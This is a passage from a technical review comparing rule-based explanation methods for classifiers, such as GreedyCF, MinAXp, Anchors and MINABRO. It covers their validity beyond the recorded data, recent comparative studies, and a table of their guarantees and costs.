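| | GreedyRuleCF (2022) | GreedyCF (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of counterfactuals | GeCo, which queries the classifier | recorded rows |
| Conditions | thresholds | equality after division into intervals |
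| Extensions kept | usually up to 50 candidates in a queue | one of the shortest |

Keeping only one extension can leave redundant conditions in the final rule, which helps explain why GreedyCF's rules had 4.54 conditions on average when 2.36 were enough. The rules would probably have been shorter with a queue of 50 candidates, as in the 2022 pseudocode.

A stage that removes redundant conditions from GreedyCF's rules would also have helped. FastAXp's procedure could do this, and it takes 0.15 seconds on average to reduce the full set of features to an irreducible rule.

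The timeouts may not carry over to the 2022 algorithm either. GreedyCF takes up to ten recorded rows at a time and computes all their minimal hitting sets. These rows can differ from the explained instance in many features. If ten rows each differed in 20 features, with none in common, they would have 20^10 minimal hitting sets, or about 10 trillion. GeCo looks for counterfactuals with few changes, and ten counterfactuals with two changes each have at most 1,024 minimal hitting sets. GreedyRuleCF would therefore spend less time on hitting sets, but it would have to run GeCo for every query.

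GreedyCF looks up counterfactuals in a table, so it cannot miss one the way GreedyRuleCF can when it searches with GeCo. GreedyCF's exclusion of every recorded counterfactual is therefore no evidence about GreedyRuleCF's reliability. The comparison also left out GeneticRuleCF, which Geng and colleagues recommend for complex classifiers and large datasets.

### Validity outside the table

The four table-based methods exclude every recorded counterfactual by construction, so their scores of 100% confirm that the programs work as intended but give no information about new inputs. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues use "global consistency" for agreement with the sample, which corresponds to data consistency here.

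This difference in standards explains why smallest data-consistent rules did badly in 2022 but well in 2026. Geng and colleagues found exceptions outside the table for most of MinSetCover's rules on the Adult dataset, but the 2026 comparison counted only exceptions inside the table.

Testing the rules on new inputs would have been easy. The largest dataset has more than 190,000 rows beyond the 10,000 used to compute the rules, and running the forest on them would have shown how often each rule fails. A solver could also have checked each rule exactly, because the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2021 method that translates a random forest's paths and majority vote into a SAT problem.

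Without such a test, one can estimate how a rule would do on similar inputs from the number of rows it covers. Suppose a dataset has 60 features, which allow 1,770 rules with two conditions. If one of these rules covers 8% of the population, about the average for CovAXp, and has no exceptions in 10,000 random rows, then with 95% confidence its precision is at least 98.6%. This bound accounts for the algorithm having chosen the rule because it had no exceptions. For a rule that covers only 0.1% of the population, or about ten of the rows, the same calculation gives no useful bound. The calculation also assumes that the forest did not train on these rows. The comparison used training data, so the true precision could be lower.

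A rule can lose precision on new inputs, as the experiment by Koriche and colleagues shows. The faster version of their program minimizes exceptions among its 1,000 samples, but its average precision error on new inputs was 22%, ranging from 3% to 69% across the datasets. A rule with five yes-or-no conditions covers only about 31 of 1,000 uniformly random inputs, so each rule was based on little evidence. An average CovAXp rule covers many more rows, so it may do better, at least on inputs that resemble the recorded ones.

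To be certain about every possible input, one would need the consensus-based rules of Mencía and colleagues. These rules cover only recorded inputs and are much longer. For a dataset with 10,000 rows and 1,617 yes-or-no features, such a rule would need at least 1,604 conditions.

### Other recent comparisons

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 support the finding that rules from Anchors are often inexact. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compares Anchors and SIS, another method based on sampling, with a method that uses a verifier to prove its explanations of neural networks valid. At most 25% of the explanations from either sampling method were sufficient for the prediction, though both ran faster than the verified method. This is stronger evidence about invalid rules than the 2022 experiment, because GeCo can miss exceptions that a complete verifier would find.

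*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) looks for contradictions between rules instead of testing each rule separately. It repeats the original Anchors experiments on income, reoffending and loan data, generating a rule for every instance in each validation set. For every dataset and model, it finds rules for different predictions that could apply to the same input, so at least one rule in each such pair must be inexact. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected such conflicts to be unlikely. Conflicts were often least common for random forests and most common for logistic regression.

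Exact methods can also be faster than Anchors when the classifier has a simple structure. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) studies linear models that don't always make a prediction. Such a model adds up weighted feature values and predicts one class if the total is above an upper threshold and the other if it is below a lower one. Between the thresholds, it makes no prediction and can leave the case to a person.

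Their program, MINABRO, finds a smallest equality rule whether or not the model makes a prediction. When the model makes one, the program can fix features in order, starting with the one that could move the total furthest towards the threshold. Suppose the total is 5, the upper threshold is 1.5, and three features could lower the total by at most 4, 2 and 1. Fixing only the first feature is enough, because the other two can lower the total no further than 2. When the model makes no prediction, the total has to stay between the two thresholds. A feature that could raise the total a lot might lower it only slightly, so no single ordering works, and MINABRO solves an integer program instead.

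On ten public datasets, MINABRO was orders of magnitude faster than both Anchors and an earlier exact method, which guarantees irreducible rules but not the smallest ones. Anchors returned shorter rules than MINABRO but does not guarantee that they hold for every input. In the comparison by Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues, rules from Anchors were longer on average than those from MinAXp. The two results are compatible because a rule can need more conditions to exclude every possible exception, as MINABRO requires, than to exclude only the exceptions in a table, as MinAXp requires.

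*ReasonX* compares Anchors with rules taken from a surrogate decision tree. Anchors again gave shorter rules, but those from ReasonX had higher precision and coverage, and ReasonX was 10 to 100 times faster. Raising the required confidence lowered coverage for Anchors but raised it for ReasonX. One possible reason is that Anchors returned a rule for every instance, while ReasonX can return none when its tree is not confident enough, which may remove the harder cases from its average.

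### Guarantees and costs

The speed ranking of the methods also differs between the 2022 and 2026 studies. In 2022, GreedyRuleCF was about 1.8 times as fast as MinSetCover on artificial classifiers with eight conditions, but in 2026 MinAXp was 14 times as fast as GreedyCF. The algorithms, solvers, tables and types of condition all changed between the studies, so neither ranking applies to the versions tested in the other study.

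The table below compares the methods' guarantees. In the first guarantee column, "no exceptions" applies only to the inputs named in the next column.

| Method | Guarantee | Inputs | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | precision above a threshold, with a stated confidence | random variations of the instance | running the classifier | under 1 second to over 600 seconds |
| Constraint program of Koriche and colleagues | a limit on the average share of exceptions, but not for each rule | the distribution that the samples come from | running the classifier | up to a 60-second limit, often reached |
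| GreedyCF | no exceptions; may have redundant conditions | recorded rows | table | 19.6 seconds on average, with some timeouts |
| FastAXp | no exceptions; irreducible | recorded rows | table | 0.15 seconds on average; time proportional to table size |
| CovAXp | no exceptions; irreducible | recorded rows | table | 0.11 seconds on average; no proven polynomial limit |
| MinAXp | no exceptions; smallest | recorded rows | table | 1.36 seconds on average; NP-hard |
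| Consensus-based rules | no exceptions; usually very long | every possible input | table | up to 2.13 seconds on average per dataset; polynomial time |
| GeneticRuleCF | no exceptions if the oracle misses none; irreducible after the removal stage | every possible input | running the classifier | many queries, each averaging 0.09 to 2.1 seconds |
| GreedyRuleCF | no exceptions if the oracle misses none; smallest if the queue also keeps every candidate | every possible input | running the classifier | up to 35 times as many queries as GeneticRuleCF |
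| Deletion with a complete solver or verifier | no exceptions; irreducible | every possible input, or those within a set distance | the model's internal structure | seconds to hours |
| MINABRO | no exceptions; smallest | every input within the feature ranges | the weights of a linear model | fast in tests; NP-hard when the model makes no prediction |

The times come from different computers, classifiers and datasets. Only those for GreedyCF, FastAXp, CovAXp and MinAXp come from a single experiment.
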